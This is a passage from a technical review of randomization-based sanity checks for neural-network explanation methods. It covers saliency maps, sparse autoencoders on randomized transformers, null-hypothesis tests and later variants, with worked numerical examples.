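| Trained | 28 | Fragments of words | part of "Procter" | 0.423 | 0.713 |
| Random, trained embeddings | 28 | The ampersand | "&" | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Random throughout | 24 | The word "vegetables" | "vegetables" | 0.000 | 0.960 |
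| Random throughout | 16 | Polite expressions of gratitude | "cou" in "couple" | 0.047 | 0.946 |

A latent that responds to one word is easy to describe, which raises the randomized models' scores. In these models, latents with lower entropy, meaning that they responded to fewer different tokens, tended to score higher. The trained model also had high-entropy latents with high scores, a difference that the average score does not show.

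In the last row, the latent scores 0.946 even though its description is wrong for the passages that the paper prints. The score may be high because the judging model can recognize a consistent set of highlights without the description. Shuffling the descriptions among the latents would show how much of the score depends on them. Paulo and colleagues use shuffled descriptions as a baseline for another of their scores, which concerns a latent's effect on the model's output.

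### Whether the autoencoder describes a real computation

An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which comes close to stating the objection to the randomization test. In the January 2026 version, Heap and colleagues focus on the weakness of the metrics but still grant that a random network arguably performs a basic computation, such as preserving or amplifying sparse structure in its input, and that autoencoders "might faithfully interpret this simple, inherent computation".

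They support this with a toy model. Let z be a list of features, few of them large at any time, and let the network's input be x = Dz + ε, where the columns of D are the features' directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The same features are present, with new directions. For example, suppose three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and W has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). The new directions are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (3, 1). If only the second feature is active, with strength 4, the input (0, 4) becomes (4, 4), which is four times that feature's new direction, (1, 1). An autoencoder that finds this direction has found something true about the random network's activations.

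Heap and colleagues generated inputs of 256 numbers from 512 features, with about five features active at a time, and passed them through a random two-layer network with a ReLU. As a control, they passed Gaussian noise through the same network. Before the network, the autoencoders reconstructed the structured inputs with much sparser latents than they used for the noise. After it, the latents for the structured data were only slightly sparser. The random network apparently produces fairly sparse outputs whatever the input.

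A random network may yield sparse latents because it carries features of the text through to its later layers, or because it creates sparse-looking structure of its own. Either would be a fact about the network's activations, but only features carried over from the text would explain why the latents match words. Heap and colleagues found some evidence for both but left open which matters more in Pythia.

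A good score is also weak evidence, in any network, that an autoencoder has found the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used data generated from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them very frequent ones. TopK, the design used in the Pythia experiments, recovered 43 percent.

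Korznikov and colleagues also randomized parts of autoencoders applied to a trained language model, Gemma-2-2B. They froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary ones. The result is less surprising for a frozen decoder than it sounds, because the score is based on when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. But it means that a good score isn't enough to defend the autoencoder's account of a random Pythia. The defence needs separate evidence, as it did for guided backpropagation.

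### Studies that separate trained from random models

Other studies have found clear differences between trained and random transformers. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose automatic scores distinguished well between the two for single-layer models. They consider this consistent with their own lower scores for small randomized models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that autoencoders extracted far more meaningful structure from chess games when the transformer was trained.

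Heap and colleagues attribute the chess result to the data. In language, a rare concept often has its own rare word, so a network that only preserves the identity of its input tokens already has sparse, meaningful features. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, is not necessarily sparse in the input. The measure may also matter, because it compares the latents with known facts about the board position, and many of these facts depend on several moves together. A latent for a single move would do badly on that comparison even if it were easy to describe.

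*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, supports the view that the choice of measure matters. It compared the trained Pythia-1B with its untrained step-0 version at layer 10. The trained model's automatic scores were only slightly higher on a variant of the test that involves identifying which passages activate a latent. The trained model did much better on sparse probing, which predicts labels such as a text's topic from a few latents. The same was true of a test that deletes latents to stop a classifier relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a person's profession.

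These comparisons are not entirely even. A simple classifier that uses the whole residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy on the trained model and 84 percent on the random one, so the random activations contain less of this information in readily usable form. Even a perfect autoencoder could not add what is missing. But the autoencoders for the random model did no better than using individual residual-stream values directly, which suggests that they had not found abstract features.

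*SAEBench* also measures how well the network's output is preserved when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Let K₀ be the change in the output distribution when zeros replace the activations, and K₁ the change when the reconstruction does. The score is (K₀ − K₁)/K₀. Suppose a trained model has a K₀ of 5 and a K₁ of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.9, and a random model has a K₀ of 0.01 and a K₁ of 0.004, which gives 0.6. The random model scores lower even though the reconstruction changes its output less in absolute terms. The actual results had this pattern. An explanation of the random model's activations can be correct even though they have little effect on the output to explain, as with a randomized classifier whose class score hardly varies.

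### Random networks as a null hypothesis

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits the network it describes. For a classifier that reads a concept from activations, T could be its accuracy. For a saliency map, the paper suggests the correlation between the map's scores and the measured effects of changing the input. The researcher computes T for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B randomized copies, and calculates

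p = (1 + number of random results at least as large as the trained one)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 99 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If the trained network were another draw from the same distribution as the random ones, it would be equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and would reach the top four at most 4 percent of the time.

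The test compared BERT with 100 randomized copies of it. A simple classifier using any layer of the trained model recognized positive film reviews far more often than guessing would, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. On a second task, identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

The paper also shows that the choice of which weights to randomize determines what a comparison with random copies measures. One test on Pythia-160m kept the trained embeddings, randomized only the layers above them, and tried to predict the coordinates of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates. This fell to about 38 percent after the random layers, while the trained model ended well above the random copies. Because the random copies keep the trained embeddings, this comparison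 measures what the layers above them contribute.

Heap and colleagues did not run such a test. Even if their three randomized versions counted as draws from one distribution, the p-value could not fall below 1/4. Each additional draw would require training new autoencoders. They report roughly 70 hours of computing per version of the largest model, so 99 random copies would occupy one graphics processor for more than nine months. For the smallest model, 99 copies would take about four days.

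### Claims about learning and claims about faithfulness

The randomization test compares two explanations with each other, while the p-value compares how well each explanation fits its own network. Suppose a method returned completely different maps for a trained network and a random one. It would pass the randomization test, but if its maps were perfectly accurate for the trained network and all 99 random copies, p would be (1 + 99)/100 = 1. A method that returned the same map for every network would fail the randomization test, yet p would be 0.01 if that map fit only the trained network.

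A high p-value therefore undermines a claim about learning, such as the claim that training gave the network a feature for vegetables, but it can't show that an explanation is unfaithful. The claim that a certain latent is active on the word "vegetables" is about faithfulness, and one can check it by looking only at the network it describes. It may be true of a trained network and of every random copy.

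*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses five alternative views, including the hope that better methods will solve the problem and the proposal to judge explanations by their usefulness. The five do not include the view that an explanation of a random network may be correct. The paper comes closest to addressing that view when it discusses parts of speech. It warns that the layers that failed to beat the random copies still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers. It identifies the effect of training with the difference between the trained network and the random copies.

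An accurate account of a random network would also count as a good explanation under the paper's own definition, which scores an explanation by its average error in answering a chosen set of questions about a given network, without reference to random copies. The paper lists as a separate kind of failure the use of one quantity to support a claim about another, as when a researcher can read a concept from a network's activations and concludes that the network computes it. Calling every plausible explanation of a random network an artefact risks a similar mistake in reverse, because it assumes that there is nothing to describe in a network that has learned nothing.

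In practice, though, the claims that matter are often about what a network has learned. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for safety mechanisms or signs of misalignment in language models, and a network would have to acquire these in training. A latent that only activates on a particular word is of little help to them, even if its description is correct. It is therefore reasonable to require a comparison with random networks for this purpose.

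The result still depends on the choice of T. A trained Pythia might not stand out from its random copies if T is the average fuzzing score, but it probably would if T is the share of latents with both high token entropy and a high score, since Heap and colleagues saw such latents mainly in the trained model. A researcher would have to choose T before running the test, or confirm it on a different model, because trying measures until the trained network stood out would bring back the false positives that the test is meant to prevent.

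## Tests that first check whether the network's function has changed

A map can stay similar after randomization either because the method missed a change in the network or because the network's output still depends on the input in much the same way. The usual test measures only the maps, so it can't distinguish these causes. Measuring the network's function as well gives four possible results, since the map and the function can each change or stay similar.

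| | Map changes | Map stays similar |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the input changes | Expected of a faithful method | Evidence of a fault |
| Dependence on the input stays similar | Evidence of a fault | Expected of a faithful method |

Both results in the right-hand column are failures under the usual test, but only the upper one counts against the method.

The lower left result counts as a pass, even though the explanation changed and the network's function didn't. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a check for this fault by Kindermans and colleagues. The check shifts the input and adjusts the network so that its output stays the same, then counts any change in the explanation as unwanted sensitivity. For instance, one can brighten every pixel by 1 and lower the first layer's bias to compensate. Gradient times input then gives a pixel with weight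 2 and original brightness 3 a score of 8 instead of 6. A defender of the method could reply that black now stands for a different baseline, so this verdict also depends on what "dependence on the input" means.

For a photograph, a network's function can be defined by the effect of hiding patches. For example, an experimenter could hide four patches of a bird picture one at a time and record how far one class score falls in a trained network and in two random ones.

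| Hidden patch | Head | Body | Branch | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost, trained network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Points lost, random network A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Points lost, random network B | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A method that ranks the patches in the same order (head, body, branch, sky) for the trained network and both random networks fails the randomization test both times. The ranking is correct for network A, though a faithful map should also show that the effects are only about a tenth as large as in the trained network. It is wrong for network B, because the true effects there have a rank correlation of −0.6 with those in the trained network.

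Real cases are less clear-cut because dependence on the input changes by degrees. The experimenter has to compare the similarity of the maps with the similarity of the measured effects, treating signs the same way in both.

### What a failure is worth without the check

A calculation with made-up rates shows why the extra measurement matters. Suppose that half of all explanation methods are unfaithful and that 90 percent of the unfaithful ones fail the randomization test. If a fraction q of the faithful ones fail too, Bayes' rule gives

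P(unfaithful | fail) = (0.5 × 0.9)/(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × q) = 0.9/(0.9 + q).

A method that fails is unfaithful with probability 0.95 if q = 0.05, but only 0.64 if q = 0.5. The failure multiplies the odds of unfaithfulness by 18 in the first case and by 1.8 in the second. When q = 0.5, a pass is more informative than a failure, since it lowers the probability of unfaithfulness from 0.5 to 0.17.

The value of q depends on the network and on which weights the experimenter randomizes. Randomizing one branch of a very deep residual network may hardly change the function, in which case nearly every faithful method would fail. At q = 0.9, a failure carries no information. Repeating the test on more photographs doesn't help much, because whatever kept the first map similar will usually keep the others similar.

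A better design would lower q without letting more unfaithful methods through.

### Tasks in which the correct map has to change

One way to lower q is to choose a task for which the trained network must depend on different pixels than a random network does. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) do this for the gradient map and guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They study only weight randomization, not label shuffling.

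They start from the fact that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. If a random network represents the picture well, its map could reasonably mark the digit. A correct map of the trained network also seems to mark the digit, so the two maps could agree even if the method has no fault. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single object in the centre.

Yona and Greenfeld express this in a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The task T determines which images X the experimenter uses and what the trained network learns. The saliency map S depends on the image and on M, which records whether the network is trained or random. They argue that the task confounds the comparison, meaning that it influences both the model and the map and so distorts the apparent effect of one on the other. Their remedy is to average over tasks:

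Λ(x) = Σₜ [S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x).

Here Mₜ is the network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that image x came from task t. The original test uses only one ordinary task.

The term "confounding" is slightly inaccurate here. In their graph, the task can distort the comparison only through the image, and the randomization test blocks that path by using the same image for both maps. The task matters because it determines which trained network is compared, and therefore how much the two functions differ. The practical lesson is still that the result for one task may not hold for another. Averaging across tasks could also hide changes in a pixel whose score rises in one task and falls in another.

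In the first new task, the network classifies MNIST digits as complete or incomplete, and half of the images have the bottom of the digit deleted. An intact digit could come from this task or from ordinary digit recognition. If both tasks are equally common, the weights in the formula are 1/3 for the new task and 2/3 for the old one, because only half of the new task's images are intact. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for the network trained on the old task as for the random network, but a clearly different map for the network trained on the new task. Λ(x) is therefore about a third of that difference rather than zero.

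In the second experiment, Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. They trained one network to classify the images by what was added and another to classify them by digit, and both reached a test accuracy of 0.99. For each network, both methods marked the object that determined the answer, and the maps looked different from those of a random network.

The third experiment uses pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed together. One comes from a group of five classes that includes espresso and banana, and the other from a group that includes baboon and payphone. The correct label is always the class of the picture from the first group, which can be in either position. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 until its accuracy was about 0.77, compared with 0.2 for guessing. For an espresso next to a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps marked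 only the espresso. The maps from a random ResNet-18 and from the pretrained one before fine-tuning marked both pictures.

These tasks are designed to put the comparison in the top row of the two-by-two table. A network must use the digit to name it reliably, but nothing makes a random network favor the digit over the rectangle. The random ResNet-50 whose feature maps located objects suggests that marking both pictures may even be correct for the random network. The tasks also establish roughly what a correct explanation of the trained network should mark, which ordinary photographs do not. This is less certain at an accuracy of 0.77 than at 0.99, because the network may have used the wrong picture in some pairs.

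Guided backpropagation failed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* but passed on the new tasks. The gradient map passed both times. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so it shows that guided backpropagation can respond clearly to training, but not how often or how strongly.

It also doesn't show that guided backpropagation is free of the fault described earlier. The networks that named the digit and the shape had separate weights in every layer, and guided backpropagation's maps do depend on the lower layers. If one network's lower layers learned to ignore rectangles, the rectangle would disappear from its map even if the map reflected nothing the upper layers did. The same could be true of the pairs of pictures, depending on which layers the fine-tuning changed. A harder test would train one network to name both the digit and the shape, then switch the class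 being explained, so that both maps came from the same lower layers.

Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle that an explanation of a model should depend on the model. They conclude that the test, carried out carefully, may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, and that it gives no reason to prefer the gradient map to guided backpropagation. Their design probably lowers both failure rates in the calculation above. If 5 percent of faithful methods and 30 percent of unfaithful ones failed, a method that failed would be unfaithful with probability 0.86, but one that passed would still be unfaithful with probability 0.42. They suggest comparing methods on one specially built task at a time instead of trying to rule a method out altogether.

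### Leaving out what randomization cannot change

Binder and colleagues keep the ordinary task and suggest removing the parts of the comparison that have to stay the same. The two fixes address two of their reasons for expecting similar explanation maps after partial randomization.

The first repair excludes pixels that the trained lower layers ignore. The experimenter uses an attribution method to trace the activations of the last trained layer back to the pixels, and compares the two maps only at pixels with a non-zero score. In the earlier example, where that layer ignored half the pixels, this lowers the unsigned rank correlation from about 0.86 to 0. It doesn't lower the correlation for an edge detector, which ignores the network and so produces two identical maps.

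Almost every pixel of a photograph probably affects the lower layers a little, so keeping all non-zero scores would remove hardly anything, and the choice of any higher threshold would affect the result. The selection also relies on an attribution method that may be wrong. Changing each patch and measuring how far the activations move would avoid that problem but take more computation. Neither version addresses another of their reasons, that strongly activated regions tend to stay important under new weights.

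The second repair, for residual networks, leaves out the part of the map that comes through the skip connection and checks whether the rest has changed. In the earlier example with four pixels, this lowers the cosine similarity from 0.95 to 0. Layer-wise relevance propagation lets the experimenter trace the two parts separately. For a method that satisfies the linearity principle, one could instead compute the map for the network with the branch deleted and subtract it from the full network's map.

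Subtraction doesn't work for guided backpropagation, because the map of the whole network is not the sum of the maps of its parts. For example, if the skip connection and the branch send signals of −2 and 3 backwards to the same active ReLU, guided backpropagation passes on 1 when the signals are combined first. When they are computed separately, it sets the negative signal to 0, and the results add up to 3. The subtraction fix is therefore hardest to apply to a method whose test result is disputed.

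Binder and colleagues present both repairs as directions for further work. They doubt that the repairs will generalize, because the repairs are hard to define formally or have to fit individual architectures. Neither repair helps after full randomization, when no trained layers remain and the part of the score that passes through the skip connections changes too.

In the meantime they would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check and would not use it to compare two methods that both pass. That check needs a standard for what counts as a change. A deterministic method always returns the same map for the same network and image, so if its maps for the trained and random networks differ by more than rounding error, the weights caused the difference. For a method that samples, such as LIME, the experimenter could run it several times on the trained network and check whether the trained and random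 networks' maps differ more than the repeated runs do. Pure noise, which scores well on the usual test, would fail this version because its maps differ just as much when the network stays the same.

A check this lenient rejects very few methods. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods, including guided backpropagation, and all ten passed because their maps changed to some degree.

### Averaging away the noise

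Hedström and colleagues proposed two replacements for the test in a 2023 workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and gave fuller results in the 2024 paper that also compared the two orders of randomization. Both replacements are meant to stop noisy methods from scoring well.

The smooth variant still measures similarity. It adds random noise ηᵢ to the image N times, averages the resulting maps for each network, and compares the averages:

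similarity[(1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ; f), (1/N) Σᵢ Φ(x + ηᵢ; f̂)].

Here Φ is the explanation method, f the trained network and f̂ the randomized one. The researchers tried up to 300 noisy copies and found that results changed little beyond 50.

They used 1,000 ImageNet images and randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the bottom up. Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of gradient-based methods, which therefore did worse, but hardly affected guided backpropagation or LRP-z⁺. Some of the gradient's apparent sensitivity to the weights was due to noise. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes doesn't explain most of the difference between methods.

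Hedström and colleagues point out that noise is arguably a property of the method, so a test that removes it may misrepresent what users get. A person who looks at a single gradient map sees the noisy version. Averaging gradient maps to reduce the noise in effect replaces the gradient method with a different one, SmoothGrad.

### Measuring complexity instead of similarity

The efficient variant doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It computes one number for the complexity of each map, ξ, and reports the relative increase after full randomization:

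[ξ(random network's map) − ξ(trained network's map)]/ξ(trained network's map).

To obtain ξ, the experimenter sorts the pixel scores into 100 bins and computes the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the fraction of scores in bin i. ξ is zero when all the scores fall into one bin and highest when they are spread evenly over the bins. The test needs only two maps per image and skips the intermediate stages of a cascade.

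A method that returns new uniform noise each time scores about zero on this test, because the entropy of its output is almost the same before and after randomization. A method that always returns the same map scores exactly zero.

The interpretation depends on Hedström and colleagues' assumption that a fully randomized network, whose predicted class probabilities have higher entropy, will give a less informative explanation, and that the explanation map will therefore have higher entropy. They treat the entropy of pure noise as the limit that a perfectly faithful method would reach.

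However, entropy across classes differs from entropy across pixels. Multiplying all the output weights by ten lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities by making them less even. It also multiplies every score in a gradient map by ten, which leaves the map's entropy unchanged if the bins run from its lowest score to its highest. Evenly spread probabilities may also mean that the class scores hardly respond to the picture, in which case a correct map of how hiding each part of the picture affects a score is nearly flat.

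An example with a 100-pixel picture and a four-bin histogram shows what can go wrong. In the trained network's correct map, 90 pixels fall into one bin and 10 into another, so the entropy is 0.325.

| Correct map for the random network | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 pixels in each bin | 1.386 | 3.26 |
| 90 and 10 again, but different pixels score high | 0.325 | 0 |
| All pixels in one bin | 0 | −1 |

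A perfectly faithful method gets all three scores. In the second row, the random network depends on completely different pixels and the method correctly shows this, but the histogram doesn't record where in the picture each score belongs. The case in the third row has occurred in practice. When hiding parts of the picture had no effect on a randomized ResNet-50, LIME and KernelSHAP returned constant maps. The efficient variant would give these maps the worst possible score, even though they are correct.

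The assumption may still hold for many gradient maps. Gradients in deep random ReLU networks resemble noise, which spreads the scores over many values, whereas a trained network's map may contain a few strong scores and many weak ones. For guided backpropagation, complexity could rise for a different reason. Nie and colleagues showed that its map of a random network restores the background missing from its map of a trained one. This should usually raise the entropy.

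That may be one reason why Hedström and colleagues found that guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad under the efficient variant, the reverse of the 2018 result. The higher ranking doesn't mean that guided backpropagation's maps are right for either network. No method was consistently best across VGG-16, ResNet-18 and two small networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Random attributions usually ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP-ε, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins.

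No method reached the entropy of pure noise either, so the researchers conclude that all of them perform poorly in absolute terms. That doesn't follow if the untrained network has structure of its own. For a random filter with weights (1, 1, 1), the correct map is flat away from the ends of the strip, so a method that returned noise would be wrong.

Hedström and colleagues checked whether the new variants are more reliable by disturbing the images or the weights, slightly in some runs and severely in others. A reliable test should give similar scores and rankings after a slight disturbance and different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these requirements into a consistency score from 0 to 1 and computed it for four groups of methods on each of four combinations of network and data set. The efficient variant scored highest in nine of the 16 cases, the smooth variant in seven,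 and the original test in none.

The average scores over all 16 cases differ only slightly, at 0.65 for the efficient variant, 0.62 for the smooth one and 0.61 for the original. Most of the efficient variant's advantage comes from the two small networks. On the ImageNet networks it averages 0.625, against 0.623 for the original. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a test can give stable results while measuring the wrong property. Hedström and colleagues recommend combining several measures rather than relying on any one.

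### How researchers use the test now

Despite these criticisms, randomization tests are still among the standard evaluations. *Unifying VXAI* lists the test as a measure of fidelity and repeats its original rationale. It cites work by Binder's and Hedström's groups alongside the 2018 paper, and describes the test as suitable for any kind of explanation that has an appropriate similarity measure.

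*REPEAT* (2024) uses the efficient variant because the layer-by-layer test takes so much computation. The paper applies it to estimates of how uncertain an explanation is, though neither version was designed for this, and treats high positive values as desirable and negative ones as undesirable. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which studies satellite and aerial image classification, uses the same formula and adds a check that compares maps for different classes. It describes randomization measures as isolating the influence of the learned parameters, but the complexity score can't do that on its own, because it may stay at zero when the learned parameters completely change which pixels matter.

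*Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* (Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye, 2024) extended the weight and label-shuffling tests to explanations that come with an uncertainty estimate. On small colour photographs and Californian house-price data, ensembles (groups of separately trained networks) seemed to pass both tests consistently with guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and LIME. Two of these methods had failed at least part of the 2018 evaluation, so the result again depends on what the experimenter compares.

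The stricter requirement that maps should look entirely different is still in use. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) presents a method that masks parts of an input to explain how close two items are in a network's internal representation. The paper randomizes layers by shuffling their existing weights, and describes the desirable result as maps that "change completely". When it shuffled layers cumulatively, from the top down or from the bottom up, the correlations with the original map lay between −0.18 and 0.30. When it shuffled one layer at a time, three layers gave correlations of about 0.1 and the fourth gave 0.92.

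The last figure counts as a failure under the stricter requirement. But the method masks the input and observes the output, which gives some reason to think it reflects what the network does, so the fourth layer may have had little influence. Shuffling a layer also changes little if its weights are nearly equal. It would help to measure how much the distance between the two representations changed when only that layer was shuffled, to show whether the layer had little influence or the method is faulty.

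The May 2026 study *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* compares networks by how much their explanation maps change after randomization. It covers 11 image classifiers, five explanation methods and three data sets, two of chest X-rays and one of pets. It interprets a larger change as greater dependence on learned parameters and reports that pretraining typically increases this dependence.

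That may well be true, but a larger map change could also mean that randomization altered the pretrained network's function more, or that its maps were noisier. The networks also differ in other ways. Only two of the four pretrained models, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, have a counterpart of the same architecture trained from scratch, and the pretrained DenseNet-121 failed to converge on two of the three data sets. The study's other measures compare maps with outlines people drew around the animal or the diseased area. They show whether a map marks the expected region, which the network may not have used. Hiding the same image patches from each network before and after randomization would show how much of the extra map change reflects a change in what the network's output depends on.
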